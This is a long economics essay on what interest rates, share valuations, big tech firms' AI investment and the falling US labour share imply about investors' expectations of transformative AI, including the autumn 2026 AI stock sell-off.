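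Kung and colleagues also claim that bondholders benefit from uncertainty about growth. In their calculation, an extra percentage point of growth raises the value of the debt by 108%, while a point less lowers it by 87%. Uncertainty of half a point either way is worth about $0.7 trillion. This calculation treats a bond too much like a share in the government's future surpluses. A ten-year bond bought for $100 with a 4% coupon promises $140 in total. However large the surpluses become, it can't double in value unless yields fall far below zero, but default or high inflation could wipe out most of its value. Deflation could make the promised dollars worth more, but the Federal Reserve aims for 2% inflation and would try to prevent it. More uncertainty about the government's finances therefore seems more likely to hurt bondholders than to help them.

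The fiscal argument is weakest for growth of 30% a year. Such growth would soon make today's federal debt tiny relative to GDP, so repayment would hardly be in doubt. But in the earlier example with a 20% chance of such a boom, the payment received in the boom accounted for only about 0.1% of the price of a thirty-year real bond. Making that payment more secure could therefore raise today's price by at most about 0.1%. The added security would be worth much more to bond buyers who expected to miss out on the boom, as the workers in Maresca's model do.

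## What share prices and AI investment can show

The price of a thirty-year bond reveals little about how large an AI boom investors expect, because a fixed payment is worth almost nothing to people who have become 270 times richer. Shares seem to avoid this problem, since dividends can grow with the economy. Some economists therefore use share prices or technology companies' investment to infer beliefs about AI.

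The earlier example, with a 20% chance that growth jumps to 30% in year 10, shows both the appeal of this idea and its main difficulty. In the boom, a dividend due in year 30 that keeps pace with the economy is 270 times larger than it would otherwise have been, but under log utility each dollar of it is worth only 1/270 as much. The two effects cancel, so the boom accounts for 20% of the dividend's price today, compared with about 0.1% of the bond's. But the price is also exactly what it would be if the boom were impossible, so an investor could learn nothing about the boom from the price alone.

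### When faster growth raises share prices

With other values of σ, the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, the two effects no longer cancel. If dividends grow at rate g for ever and investors require a return R, then

price/dividend = 1/(R − g)

The required return is the safe interest rate plus the equity premium. By the Ramsey rule, the safe rate is ρ + g/σ. If k stands for ρ plus the equity premium, the formula becomes

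price/dividend = 1/(k + (1/σ − 1)g)

With k = 4% (for example, 1% for impatience and 3% for the equity premium), the ratios are:

| σ | Growth of 2% | Growth of 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33 | 50 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 17 | 12.5 |

Faster growth therefore raises share prices relative to dividends only if σ is greater than one. In that case, a small rise in the interest rate is enough to stop people from borrowing against their higher future income.

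The choice of σ determines whether a chance of a transformative AI boom raises or lowers the price of a future dividend. If σ is 2, the dividend due in year 30 is worth 16 times as much in the boom as without it, and a 20% chance of the boom makes its price today four times as high. If σ is 0.5, the same chance lowers the price by 20%, as a 20% chance of extinction would. With σ = 2, the formula also gives an infinite share price once permanent growth reaches 8%, so any sensible calculation has to assume that a boom with 30% growth ends at some point.

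The survey regressions by Chow and colleagues imply a σ of about 1.9, which would make high share prices a sign of expected growth. *Interest Rates and Equity Valuations*, a study of growth forecasts and asset prices in many countries, gives less support to that reading. It divides changes in real interest rates into those due to expected growth, those due to risk and those due to "pure discounting", a change in how much investors value the future. Only changes due to pure discounting pass one for one into share valuations. Changes due to growth or risk have either little effect or the opposite effect. A σ close to one or somewhat above it would produce the result for growth, so even a large change in expected growth might barely affect valuations.

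The formula also holds the required return, k, fixed. Valuations would rise without any change in expected growth if the equity premium fell, or if wealthy owners accepted lower returns as they grew richer, as in Caballero's model.

### High prices from not knowing

Uncertainty about a new technology can raise share prices too. Suppose a company's profits have an even chance of growing at 20% a year, compounded continuously, for fifteen years or not growing at all. They will end up either about 20 times as large or unchanged, which averages to 10.5 times as large. If growth were certain to be 10% a year, profits would end up only 4.5 times as large. The company is worth more when its growth rate is uncertain because, with compounding, fast growth adds more to profits than slow growth takes away.

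*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) models this effect. A few small firms use a new technology while the rest of the economy keeps the old one. Nobody knows how much the new technology would raise productivity, but investors learn from the small firms' results. In the baseline calibration, investors initially expect no gain, with a standard deviation of four percentage points a year. By the model's pricing equation, that uncertainty alone raises the small firms' market value relative to their capital by about 70%, as long as the rest of the economy is unlikely to adopt the technology.

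Uncertainty about a new technology raises share prices only while investors can spread the risk. If a small group of firms disappoints, their shareholders lose a little and other people are unaffected. Once the whole economy is about to depend on the technology, disappointment would make everyone poorer at the same time, so investors require a higher return for bearing the risk. With the risk aversion of 4 that Pástor and Veronesi assume, the same amount of uncertainty lowers the price after adoption seven times as strongly as it raised the price before.

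Share prices of the new firms therefore tend to rise at first, on good news about productivity, and fall later, as adoption approaches. Prices in the old economy fall gradually from the start, because its firms face the growing risk before they have the gains. Pástor and Veronesi simulated 50,000 histories, and about 2% ended in adoption. In those histories, the new firms' ratio of market value to capital fell by 2.9 on average over five years. Investors in the model never expect such a fall, which appears only in hindsight, among technologies that succeeded.

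If this is right, a fall in AI shares could mean that investors have become more confident that AI will transform the economy. Pástor and Veronesi found support for their account in American railways before the Civil War and in internet companies. Between 1997 and 2002, for instance, the tendency of Nasdaq shares to move with the wider market doubled.

In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, Gutierrez and Ready (2026) reran the original code and reached a different conclusion. The fall in prices depends on the assumption that the economy makes a single decision about whether to adopt the technology, on a date fixed in advance. Shortly before that date, a little good news can change the expected outcome from never adopting the technology to adopting it now, so risk jumps. When adoption can happen at any time, good news brings the expected date forward gradually, so risk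 also builds gradually, and higher expected profits outweigh it throughout. In the baseline calibration, the new firms' share prices then rise steadily. The ratio of market value to capital still falls, but only because capital grows faster than the share price.

They also looked for prices falling while expected profits rose, a pattern that would distinguish this mechanism from an ordinary disappointment. In the dotcom crash, profitability fell along with prices. From October 2022 to December 2025, AI companies' share prices and profitability rose together.

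Their criticism seems convincing for the later fall in prices, but it doesn't refute the first part of the theory. High prices for AI shares may still reflect how little investors know about AI's eventual profits, even if their average forecast is modest.

### AI shares as insurance

People may also buy AI shares because they fear AI will make them poorer. *Hedging the Singularity*, which AI agents wrote to a specification by Andrew Chen of the Federal Reserve Board, models a small chance each year of a sudden advance that raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, leaving the household consuming 25% less. AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%.

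The household values dividends more when it is poor. With a risk aversion of 4, a 25% fall in consumption makes an extra dollar worth about 3.2 times as much to it. In the advance, dividends on AI shares also grow by a factor of 3.2, while those on other shares grow by a factor of only 1.2. Together, these effects make AI dividends about ten times as valuable to the household and other dividends nearly four times as valuable.

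| Yearly chance of the advance | Share of advances that end in extinction | Price/dividend, AI shares | Price/dividend, other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

Extinction risk narrows the gap because owning shares doesn't insure a household against a disaster that kills everyone. Government transfers would narrow it too, because a household that expects compensation needs less insurance.

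In this model, high valuations go with low interest rates. By the same pricing rule, a 1% yearly chance of the advance (without extinction) lowers the one-year safe rate by about 2.1 percentage points, because the household also wants bonds. Someone who saw only the share prices might think investors were optimistic, even though they expected AI to make them poorer.

The model's weak point is its assumption that the people who gain most from AI do not trade public shares at the margin. Wealthy investors own a large part of the stock market, and many of them would gain from an AI boom. AI shares add to these investors' risk because the shares pay most when their owners are already rich, so these investors would pay less for them. The evidence is also thin. The paper notes that the Nasdaq index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but that part of this gap reflects faster earnings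 growth and that the S&P 500 also contains many AI companies.

Growth, uncertainty, insurance and over-optimism can each explain expensive AI shares. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, point out that any test for a bubble also tests the model that supplies the "correct" price, so a share can look too expensive either because investors are wrong or because the model has left something out. They judge that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some segments, such as privately held AI developers and applications that make little profit. The chipmaker Nvidia, by contrast, had $81.6 billion of revenue in one quarter to support its price.

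### What company spending implies

Wachter and Wachter avoid some of these problems by studying what companies buy. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together invested $155 billion in 2022. Their forecasts for 2026 total about $755 billion, or 2.4% of US GDP, compared with a peak of about 1.5% in the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s. Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027, although no firm had yet issued formal guidance for that year.

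The calculation assumes that a firm invests until one more data centre would earn only the return its investors require. If AI becomes *x* times as productive, firms will want *x* times as much AI capital. As long as the required return has not changed, it cancels out, so its value is not needed.

The rest is arithmetic. AI equipment loses about a quarter of its value each year, so spending of $155 billion in 2022 would have maintained a stock of $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027, firms have to replace one year's wear on the old stock, expand it *x*-fold, and then replace three years' wear on the larger stock:

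2,452 = 620 × [0.25 + (x − 1) + 0.75x]

The left side is total spending over the four years, in billions of dollars. The solution is *x* ≈ 2.7, so firms are investing as if AI had become 2.7 times as productive.

To look beyond 2027, Wachter and Wachter add a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030.

| Their name for the scenario | Further jumps | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | Average extra growth a year | AI's share of output |
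|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5.4% | 0.8 points | 8% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19.7% | 2.8 points | 19% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58.2% | 8.3 points | 39% |

Even the "singularity" scenario falls far short of 30% annual growth. Only the moderate scenario follows from the investment data. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% figure because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty, and did not estimate it from spending. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, treats the moderate scenario as the most useful for decisions and the other two as tail cases. The moderate scenario is still striking, and Wachter and Wachter contrast it with the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate, built up from individual work tasks, that AI would raise productivity by about 0.7% over ten years.

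Managers may be wrong, and Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the spending may be a bubble, like the fibre-optic networks of the late 1990s. Firms may also be racing for a market that only a few of them can win, each investing as if it will be a winner, so that together they build too much. To check how much this matters, Wachter and Wachter repeated the calculation for each firm separately, as if it expected to be the sole survivor. The implied jump ranges from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. These figures show how optimistic each firm must be, but not that all of them can be right at once. Spending might instead understate the gain. For example, a firm protecting a monopoly would build less than the technology justified.

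A more basic limit is the short life of the equipment. A data centre full of chips that lose a quarter of their value each year has to earn most of its return within a few years, so spending in 2026 depends mainly on what managers expect for the late 2020s and early 2030s. Expectations for the 2040s affect it very little, though they matter a great deal for the price of a thirty-year bond.

Wachter and Wachter use share prices again for the period after 2030. In May 2026, the S&P 500 stood at about 94 times its dividends, a dividend yield of 1.06%. They add an assumed equity premium of 5% to a thirty-year TIPS yield of 2.7% to get a required real return of about 8%. Subtracting the dividend yield leaves expected dividend growth of about 7% a year. If all of that growth comes from productivity jumps that each add 170%, the yearly probability of a jump must be about 4%.

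This step is much weaker than the one based on investment. It applies the expected growth of the whole S&P 500 to the AI sector and assumes that none of it is ordinary growth. The dividend yield also leaves out the cash that companies return by buying back their own shares. If buybacks added two percentage points to the yield, expected growth would be about 5% and the yearly probability about 3%. An equity premium of 3% instead of 5% would lower the estimate by a similar amount.

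Wachter and Wachter also calculate how such jumps would affect interest rates. With σ = 1 and a risk aversion of 3, the safe rate in an economy that AI already dominates is 4.16%, compared with 3.63% without AI, while the equity premium rises from 0.39% to 3.53%. The safe rate moves little because uncertainty about the jumps also makes people save more. On these numbers, someone watching bond yields would see little sign of AI, even though the expected return on shares would rise a great deal.

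Investors can observe prices but not expected returns. In this model, σ is one, so the extra growth and the extra return from AI cancel, as they did for the dividend in year 30. The ratio of price to consumption is therefore 49.5 with or without AI. Windfall Trust adds that the model covers only the benefits of AI. Chow and colleagues find that AI's effect on the equity premium is ambiguous if misaligned AI could destroy the value of companies.

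### Profits taken from someone else

A share index can also rise because shareholders expect to receive a larger share of national income, even if the economy grows no faster. Suppose national income is 100, of which listed companies earn 10 in profit. If AI lets them replace some workers and keep 2 that they used to pay in wages, their profits rise by 20%, and share prices should rise by about the same amount, although national income is still 100.

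If investors expect a one-time transfer from wages to profits, share prices rise before dividends do. With σ = 2 and growth of 2%, the price/dividend ratio would rise from 33 to 40. An analyst who used the valuation formula would wrongly conclude that investors now expected permanent growth of 3%. Higher markups would have the same effect, as would profits won from foreign or unlisted companies. If listed AI companies take profits from other listed companies, AI shares rise but the index does not change.

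An AI company that takes $100 billion of revenue from existing software firms can justify building many data centres, but the economy gains only to the extent that the company's product is better or cheaper. Wachter and Wachter exclude such transfers by treating the AI sector's revenue as new output.

A transfer of income to profits can raise share prices only so far, because profits can't exceed national income. In the example, shares could rise tenfold at most. Thirty years of an AI boom could raise them much further, but a tenfold rise is still far larger than any rise so far that someone might want to explain.

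An economy could also grow very fast while its shareholders did only moderately well. Pástor and Veronesi observe that new technology tends to raise productivity permanently but profits only temporarily, because competition eventually passes the gains on to workers and consumers.

### The fall of autumn 2026

AI shares fell sharply in November 2026. On 5 November, two days after the US midterm elections, the S&P 500 lost 4.4% and the Nasdaq entered a correction (a fall of at least 10% from its peak). *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the fall to votes to limit data centres. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (Reuters, in The Korea Times, 2026) also mentions worries about financing, construction delays and the returns on AI spending. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could threaten about 30% of the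 US data-centre capacity expected to open in 2028. The Nasdaq 100 fell by more than 4% again on 25 November, according to *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (The Irish Times, 2026).

On 4 December, technology shares in the S&P 500 lost more than 3.8%. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's target for the quarter. Nvidia fell 7.8% after a report that it would miss the deadline for filing its quarterly accounts.

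Most of this news concerned the next two or three years, and such news can move share prices a lot without changing anyone's view of the 2040s. Suppose investors come to expect all of an AI company's profits two years later than before. At the 15% required return that Wachter and Wachter use for AI investments, the company loses 24% of its value (1 − 1/1.15²). The same delay to transformative AI would hardly affect a thirty-year bond. In the example with a 20% chance of a boom starting in year 10, moving the start to year 12 leaves the yield almost unchanged, because the boom would still make people more than 100 times richer by year 30.

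Lower forecasts of AI profits are a simpler explanation for the fall than the one Pástor and Veronesi's model suggests, that AI has become so important that its risks now threaten the whole economy. Lower forecasts also fit what Gutierrez and Ready found for the dotcom crash. The model's explanation would require other shares to fall as well and expected AI profits to keep rising. But the Dow Jones index, which contains many older companies, rose for seven trading days in a row up to 2 December, while the Nasdaq 100 fell that day, according to the German market report *Wall Street Schluss* (2026). And OpenAI's revenue was reported to have stopped growing.

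Bond yields don't settle the matter, because any of several causes could explain their small fall on 4 December. The ten-year Treasury yield fell from 5.08% to 5.02% that day. Under the Ramsey rule, yields should fall if investors become less confident of an AI boom. If AI shares were insurance for workers, less fear of AI should have raised safe yields instead. But the government also reported that day that the US had lost 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of 85,000, and traders reduced their bets on interest-rate rises in 2027. Xinhua attributes the fall in yields to investors seeking safety.

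The companies' spending plans may be a better guide to how far expectations have changed. If the five firms kept their 2027 spending at the $755 billion forecast for 2026, instead of raising it to $1,090 billion, the productivity jump implied by Wachter and Wachter's equation would shrink only from 2.7 to 2.4 times. Managers would have to cut planned spending much more deeply before it suggested that they no longer expected a large gain from AI this decade.

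## Labour share, profits and market power

Automation would presumably move income from workers to the owners of machines. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put American workers' share of output at 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since its series began in 1947. The index in the Bureau's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) implies that the share fell to about 52.4% in the third quarter. On a broader measure, employees' pay came to 49.6% of all US income. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that 2026 could be the first year since records began in 1929 in which that figure is below half.

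Roughly 8 of the 11.5 points of decline in the US labour share came before businesses used large language models. The share was 63.9% in early 2000, according to Popular Information, and the Bureau's index implies about 56% in 2017. In a speech reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr said that the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. Scheid (2026), writing for S&P Global, attributes the recent fall at least partly to AI.

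Because the labour share measures income already paid, it can give early warning only if it moves before growth does. So far it has fallen for a quarter of a century without a boom in growth. Output per hour rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 (the Bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent from third quarter 2025*), the same as the average since 1947 (the Bureau's *Productivity and Costs*, 2026).

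### What automation does to the labour share

Suppose production consists of many equally important tasks, each done by either a person or a machine. Machines do a fraction *m* of them, and a machine costs *c* times as much as a person would for the same task. The labour share is then

labour share = (1 − m) / [(1 − m) + m × c^(1−η)]

where η measures how readily buyers switch towards tasks that become cheaper. If η is below one, the tasks complement each other. A hospital whose AI reads scans for almost nothing still needs nurses, so more of its budget goes to nurses. With η = 0.5, the labour share is:

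| Tasks that machines do | Machine costs as much as a person | One hundredth as much | One ten-thousandth as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 90% | 10% | 53% | 92% |
| 99% | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Automating more tasks lowers the labour share, but if η is below one, making the machines cheaper raises it, because spending shifts to the tasks people still do. An economy could therefore grow enormously while workers kept half of its income, as long as a few essential tasks needed a person. Once machines could do those tasks too, the labour share would collapse. If η were above one, cheaper machines would also lower the labour share, because buyers would readily switch to machine-made goods. Economists have estimated values of η both above and below one.

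### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a fuller version of this model, with η = 0.5, to explore how AI might affect the US economy by 2030. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published it in September. The scenarios are illustrations and have no probabilities attached. Each starts from a labour share of 60%, a conventional figure that is higher than the Bureau's.

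| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Part of that work AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| Labour share | about 59% | about 56% | 45% |

The paper reports the 45%, and the other two labour shares follow from its equations. In the substantial scenario, the wages for automated tasks go to the owners of capital, which lowers the labour share by 6.8% of its starting value after allowing for new human tasks. Spending then shifts towards the remaining human tasks, which adds back 2.0%. Firms also bid up the price of scarce capital, which subtracts another 1.5%.

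Even in the extreme scenario, growth reaches only 15% a year, well below the 30% threshold. The scenario covers office and professional work but not rapid advances in robotics, so workers still do most of the physical tasks that keep the labour share up.

Weak AI can lower the labour share more than powerful AI does. Suppose AI takes over a tenth of human work, no new tasks appear and the price of capital stays the same. If AI does the work 10% more cheaply, the labour share falls from 60% to about 54%, but productivity rises by only 0.6%. If it does the work 55% more cheaply, the labour share falls to 56% and productivity rises by nearly 5%. Mediocre automation could therefore lower the labour share well before growth picks up, but this would be an early warning only if the technology later improved.

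The scenarios barely differ until after 2027. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI accounted for about 1.4% of all work in mid-2026. Their equations imply that this would have lowered the labour share by between 0.2 and 0.7 points since 2024, depending on how much of the work AI does alone. The Bureau's measure fell by about 0.9 points in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so AI could explain a fair part of the fall. But statistical revisions are about as large as AI's estimated effect. In January, Fortune (2026) reported a share of 53.8% for the third quarter of 2025, while the Bureau's current index implies 53.3% for the same quarter.

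Relative wages might distinguish the effects of AI from those of market power better than the labour share does. In the extreme scenario, pay in office and professional jobs is eventually 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, while pay in all other jobs is 34% higher. A general rise in firms' market power would also lower the labour share, but it would not obviously raise electricians' pay relative to accountants'. Korinek and colleagues describe AI's effects on the labour market so far as relatively muted, with mixed evidence on starting pay in exposed occupations.

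### Other reasons for the fall

If every firm charges the same markup, the labour share equals labour's share of total costs divided by the markup. When labour makes up 76% of costs and firms charge 8% above cost, workers receive 70% of income. If firms raise the markup to 15%, workers receive 66%, even though machines have not replaced any workers.

Simcha Barkai's *Declining Labor and Capital Shares* (2020) estimates the share of US non-financial companies' income that went to paying for capital, by multiplying the value of their capital by the return that investors required. Between 1984 and 2014 this capital share fell by about a fifth, while the labour share fell by about a tenth. Pure profit, the income left after paying for labour and capital, grew a great deal. This counts against the idea that machines were replacing workers, because payments for machines should then have risen.

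De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, used company accounts to estimate markups by comparing each firm's sales with its spending on inputs that it can adjust quickly. They found that the average markup rose from 21% above marginal cost in 1980 to 61% in 2016. Taken literally, that rise would cut the labour share from 64% to 48%, but the actual share was still about 56% in 2017. This is partly because firms also spend more on overheads such as management and marketing, which the markup has to cover. Average profits rose much less than markups, from about 1% to 8% of sales.

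Cheaper capital goods may also have lowered the labour share. *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis and Neiman, 2014) attributes about half of the worldwide decline to the falling price of investment goods, which fell mainly because of computers. This explanation works only if firms readily replace workers with capital when capital gets cheaper. Many other estimates suggest they don't, in which case cheaper capital would raise the labour share, as it does along the rows of the first table above.

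Trade and weaker unions probably contributed too. GDN Online mentions both, and Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin considered offshoring labour-intensive production the leading explanation in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (2013). They also found that about a third of the published decline came from the way statisticians estimate the wages of self-employed people. A shopkeeper earns a single income, and statisticians have to decide how much of it is pay for work and how much is a return on the shop.

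The measured labour share also depends on how statisticians treat intangible capital, such as software, research and brands. US statisticians once treated spending on software and research as a running cost, like electricity. They now count it as investment, which raises recorded output and capital income but leaves wages unchanged. Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng (2020), in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital*, found that this change accounts for the entire long-run fall in the US labour share. The accounting change and rising markups can't both explain the whole fall.

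Profits in 2026 are also too widespread for AI to be their main cause. After-tax profits rose from 5.8% of GDP in 2000 to 12.2% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High* (Baker, 2026). Between 2019 and the second quarter of 2026, profits rose by 303% in computers and electronics, but by 590% in fossil fuels.

### Separating market power from risk

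Barkai's method depends on the return that investors require. If that return is higher than an analyst assumes, some of what looks like pure profit is really payment for risk. Emmanuel Farhi and François Gourio (2018), in *Accounting for Macro-Finance Trends*, dealt with this by requiring one model to match interest rates, share prices, profits and investment together. Their US data, rounded, are:

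| | 1984–2000 | 2001–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe real interest rate | 2.8% | −0.4% |
| Dividend yield on shares | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| Trend growth of output | 3.5% | 2.8% |
| Yearly fall in the relative price of capital goods | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| Investment as a share of the capital stock | 8.1% | 7.2% |
| Profit as a share of the capital stock | 14.0% | 14.9% |
| Capital's recorded share of income | 29.9% | 34.0% |

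A simplified version of their accounting takes four steps:

1. **Required return.** By the valuation formula in the previous section, the return that shareholders require equals the dividend yield plus growth, which gives 5.9% for the earlier period and 4.8% for the later one. Subtracting the safe rate gives an equity premium of 3.1%, rising to 5.2%.
2. **Depreciation.** Investment replaces worn-out capital and lets the stock grow. The stock grows as fast as output plus the yearly fall in the price of capital goods, so depreciation is 8.1 − 3.5 − 1.8 = 2.8%, and later 3.3%.
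3. **Cost of capital.** An owner needs the required return and must also cover depreciation and the falling price of the equipment. The total is 10.5%, and later 9.2%.
4. **Pure profit.** Firms earned 14.0% on their capital, or 3.5 points more than it cost. Later they earned 14.9%, or 5.7 points more. As a share of output, pure profit rose from 7.5% to 13%, so the markup rose from about 8% to 15%.

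Labour's share of total costs comes out at 76% in both periods. On this accounting, labour's share of income fell from 70% to 66% entirely because of higher markups. Automation would have reduced labour's share of costs, but there is no sign of that up to 2016.

The markup estimate depends heavily on share and bond data. An analyst who used only the safe rate and assumed that the premium had stayed at 3.1% would have put the later markup at 22% and estimated a rise in market power twice as large.

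Counting unrecorded intangible capital makes the rise in pure profit smaller. Suppose that in the later period firms also owned unrecorded software, know-how and brands worth half as much as their recorded capital. Their true profits were higher than recorded, because some of their recorded costs were investment, but they also needed to earn a return on more capital. In a steadily growing economy, the net effect lowers pure profit by the dividend yield on the extra capital, here about one percentage point of recorded capital. If firms had no such capital in the earlier period, pure profit rose from 3.5% to 4.7% of recorded capital instead of 5.7%, which removes nearly half of the increase. Farhi and Gourio concluded that market power, risk premia and unmeasured intangibles had all risen.

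Their method estimates the growth investors expect from past growth, which is a serious problem if investors expect AI to change growth. With the dividend and TIPS yields of May 2026 (1.06% and about 2.7%) and growth still at 2.8%, the required return would be 3.9% and the equity premium only 1.2%. If the other figures kept their 2001–2016 values, pure profit would be 15% of output. With the 5% premium and nearly 7% dividend growth in Wachter and Wachter's calculation, pure profit would be only 6%. It is therefore hard to distinguish beliefs about AI from market power in 2026, even with all these prices.

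Interest rates can help distinguish automation from market power as the cause of a falling labour share. Firms with more market power tend to invest less, which lowers the real rate, whereas automation makes firms want more capital, which raises it. Reuters columnist Mike Dolan reports that Dario Perkins of TS Lombard found a close correlation between the wage share and estimates of r*. Perkins concludes that either the wage share will recover or bond yields won't stay high. Economists at Barclays, however, expect AI to raise r* while robots push the labour share down further. The falling labour share, heavy investment and high yields of 2026 look more like the effects of automation than of growing market power. But public debt could also explain the high yields, and five technology companies account for much of the investment.

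### How much of the stock market's rise came from workers

Greenwald, Lettau and Ludvigson, in *How the Wealth Was Won* (2025), estimated why the value of US companies grew so much between 1989 and 2017. They modelled how changes in economic growth, the division of income, interest rates and the price of risk each affect what investors will pay for a share. They attribute about 40% of the increase to income moving to shareholders, mostly from workers, and about 25% to economic growth. Lower risk premia and lower interest rates account for the rest. Between 1952 and 1988, share values grew far more slowly, and economic growth alone would have raised them by more than they actually rose.

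The 40% depends on how long investors expected the higher profits to last. A permanent 20% rise in profits would raise share prices by 20%. If investors instead expected half of the remaining gain to disappear every five years, prices would rise by only about 4.5%, assuming a price/dividend ratio of 25. Greenwald and his co-authors estimate this persistence from past data, which contain few large and lasting changes in the division of income.

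The same shift could be inflating share values now. After-tax profits have roughly doubled as a share of GDP since 2000. If investors paid the same price for each dollar of profit, that alone would roughly double the value of shares relative to GDP.

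## Whether investors would price in transformative AI

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish suggested that real yields were low in 2023 either because transformative AI was far off or because investors were badly underestimating it. They leaned towards the first explanation, because anyone who spotted such a large mistake could make a great deal of money from it. Their critics think most investors had never considered transformative AI, in which case low yields are not evidence about it.

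### The profit from being right early

The efficient-market argument requires only that some people with enough capital understand AI and trade until the price is roughly right, even if the average investor does not understand it. To show how much money was at stake, Chow and colleagues calculated how much value US government bonds would lose if yields rose by three percentage points. The bonds in private hands were worth about $17 trillion and would lose about 12% of their value, or $2 trillion. Roughly half of that loss would fall on bonds with more than ten years to run. Even the small fraction of the $2 trillion that a single trader could collect would be a fortune.

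The simplest way to bet on higher yields is to short a long-term bond. The trader borrows a bond, sells it, and later buys one back to return to the lender. Suppose a thirty-year inflation-linked bond pays $2.75 a year and sells for $100, for a real yield of 2.75%. If the yield jumps to 4.75%, the price falls to $68.40 and the trader gains $31.60. The formula used earlier, −ln(1 − *p*)/30, implies a two-percentage-point rise if investors go from ignoring transformative AI to giving it a 45% chance within thirty years.

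Waiting is expensive for the short seller, at about $2 a year. They have to pay the bond's owner the $2.75 a year, plus perhaps $0.50 to borrow the bond, and might earn $1.25 in real interest on the sale proceeds.

| When the yield rises by two points | Price to buy the bond back | Gain before costs | Cost of waiting | Net profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | $68.40 | $31.60 | $0 | $31.60 |
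| After 5 years | $71.10 | $28.90 | $10 | $18.90 |
| After 10 years | $74.50 | $25.50 | $20 | $5.50 |
| After 15 years | $78.90 | $21.10 | $30 | −$8.90 |

If yields otherwise don't change, the trade makes money on average when the chance of such a jump is above about 6% a year. Anyone who expects transformative AI by the early 2030s, and expects others to see it coming, should think the chance is much higher than that.

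Borrowing at a fixed rate is the other way to act on the belief. A short seller normally has to leave the sale proceeds as collateral, so they profit only if the bond's price falls. A borrower can spend the money immediately. If the belief is correct, they benefit even if other investors never come to share it, because the repayments fall due when money matters less or after humans have gone extinct. Chow and colleagues suggest that philanthropists with short timelines borrow to fund work on AI safety. Few people can borrow for thirty years at close to the government's rate, though. For most households the only option is a mortgage, which is limited by their income and the value of their house.

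### When the money arrives too late

Trading profits are worth little if they come after an AI boom has already made people vastly richer, or just before extinction. A short seller therefore has to take profits after other investors change their minds but before transformative AI arrives, and the trade is pointless if that period lasts only a week.

Chow and colleagues reply that the trade pays when beliefs change, so the trader need not wait for AI to arrive. They argue that refusing the bet on these grounds means believing both that AI will take over very suddenly and that investors will learn almost nothing beforehand. They overstate the second condition, since refusing also makes sense if investors learn late. But AI development has so far been gradual and public, which favours their reply. In the Future of Life Institute's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*,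 Halperin adds that even secret projects leak. He describes a study of about twenty coups organised by the CIA, in which shares of companies that stood to gain rose beforehand.

### Paying for the position

A trader who is right about AI can still go broke before yields rise. Suppose the trader in the example puts up $20 of collateral for each $100 bond sold short. If the real yield falls by one point, the bond's price rises to $123, and the $23 loss exceeds the collateral. Moves of that size are common. The thirty-year real yield rose by two points in 2022, and it could fall by as much.

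Economists call such obstacles limits to arbitrage, and Halperin accepts that they are worse for trades that take longer to pay off. He gives the example of betting on American presidential elections, where people with no chance of winning can trade at unrealistic odds four years ahead because betting against them ties up money for that long. According to a commenter on the original post, nobody at the trading firm Jane Street makes interest-rate bets that might last several years, and a trader there who wanted to would have to leave and raise hundreds of millions of dollars elsewhere.

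Investors who expect transformative AI also have more attractive trades than shorting bonds. Between the end of 2022 and March 2026, the thirty-year real yield rose from 1.6% to 2.75%, which would have earned a short seller about 22% before costs. According to Halperin, Nvidia's shares rose by about 1,000% between January 2023 and his interview in 2025. Someone convinced that AI would transform the economy had good reason to buy shares in chipmakers and leave bonds alone, so these investors may have less capital in the bond market than one would expect from how many of them there are.

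An investor could also be right about AI and wrong about interest rates. In Maresca's model, as described by Marginal Revolution, yields fall slightly as growth takes off, so an investor who shorts bonds loses money.

### How many investors need to believe it

Another commenter on the post argued that traders have no estimate at all of how likely transformative AI is. On this view, bond prices contain no forecast of it, because prices only combine what traders have thought about.

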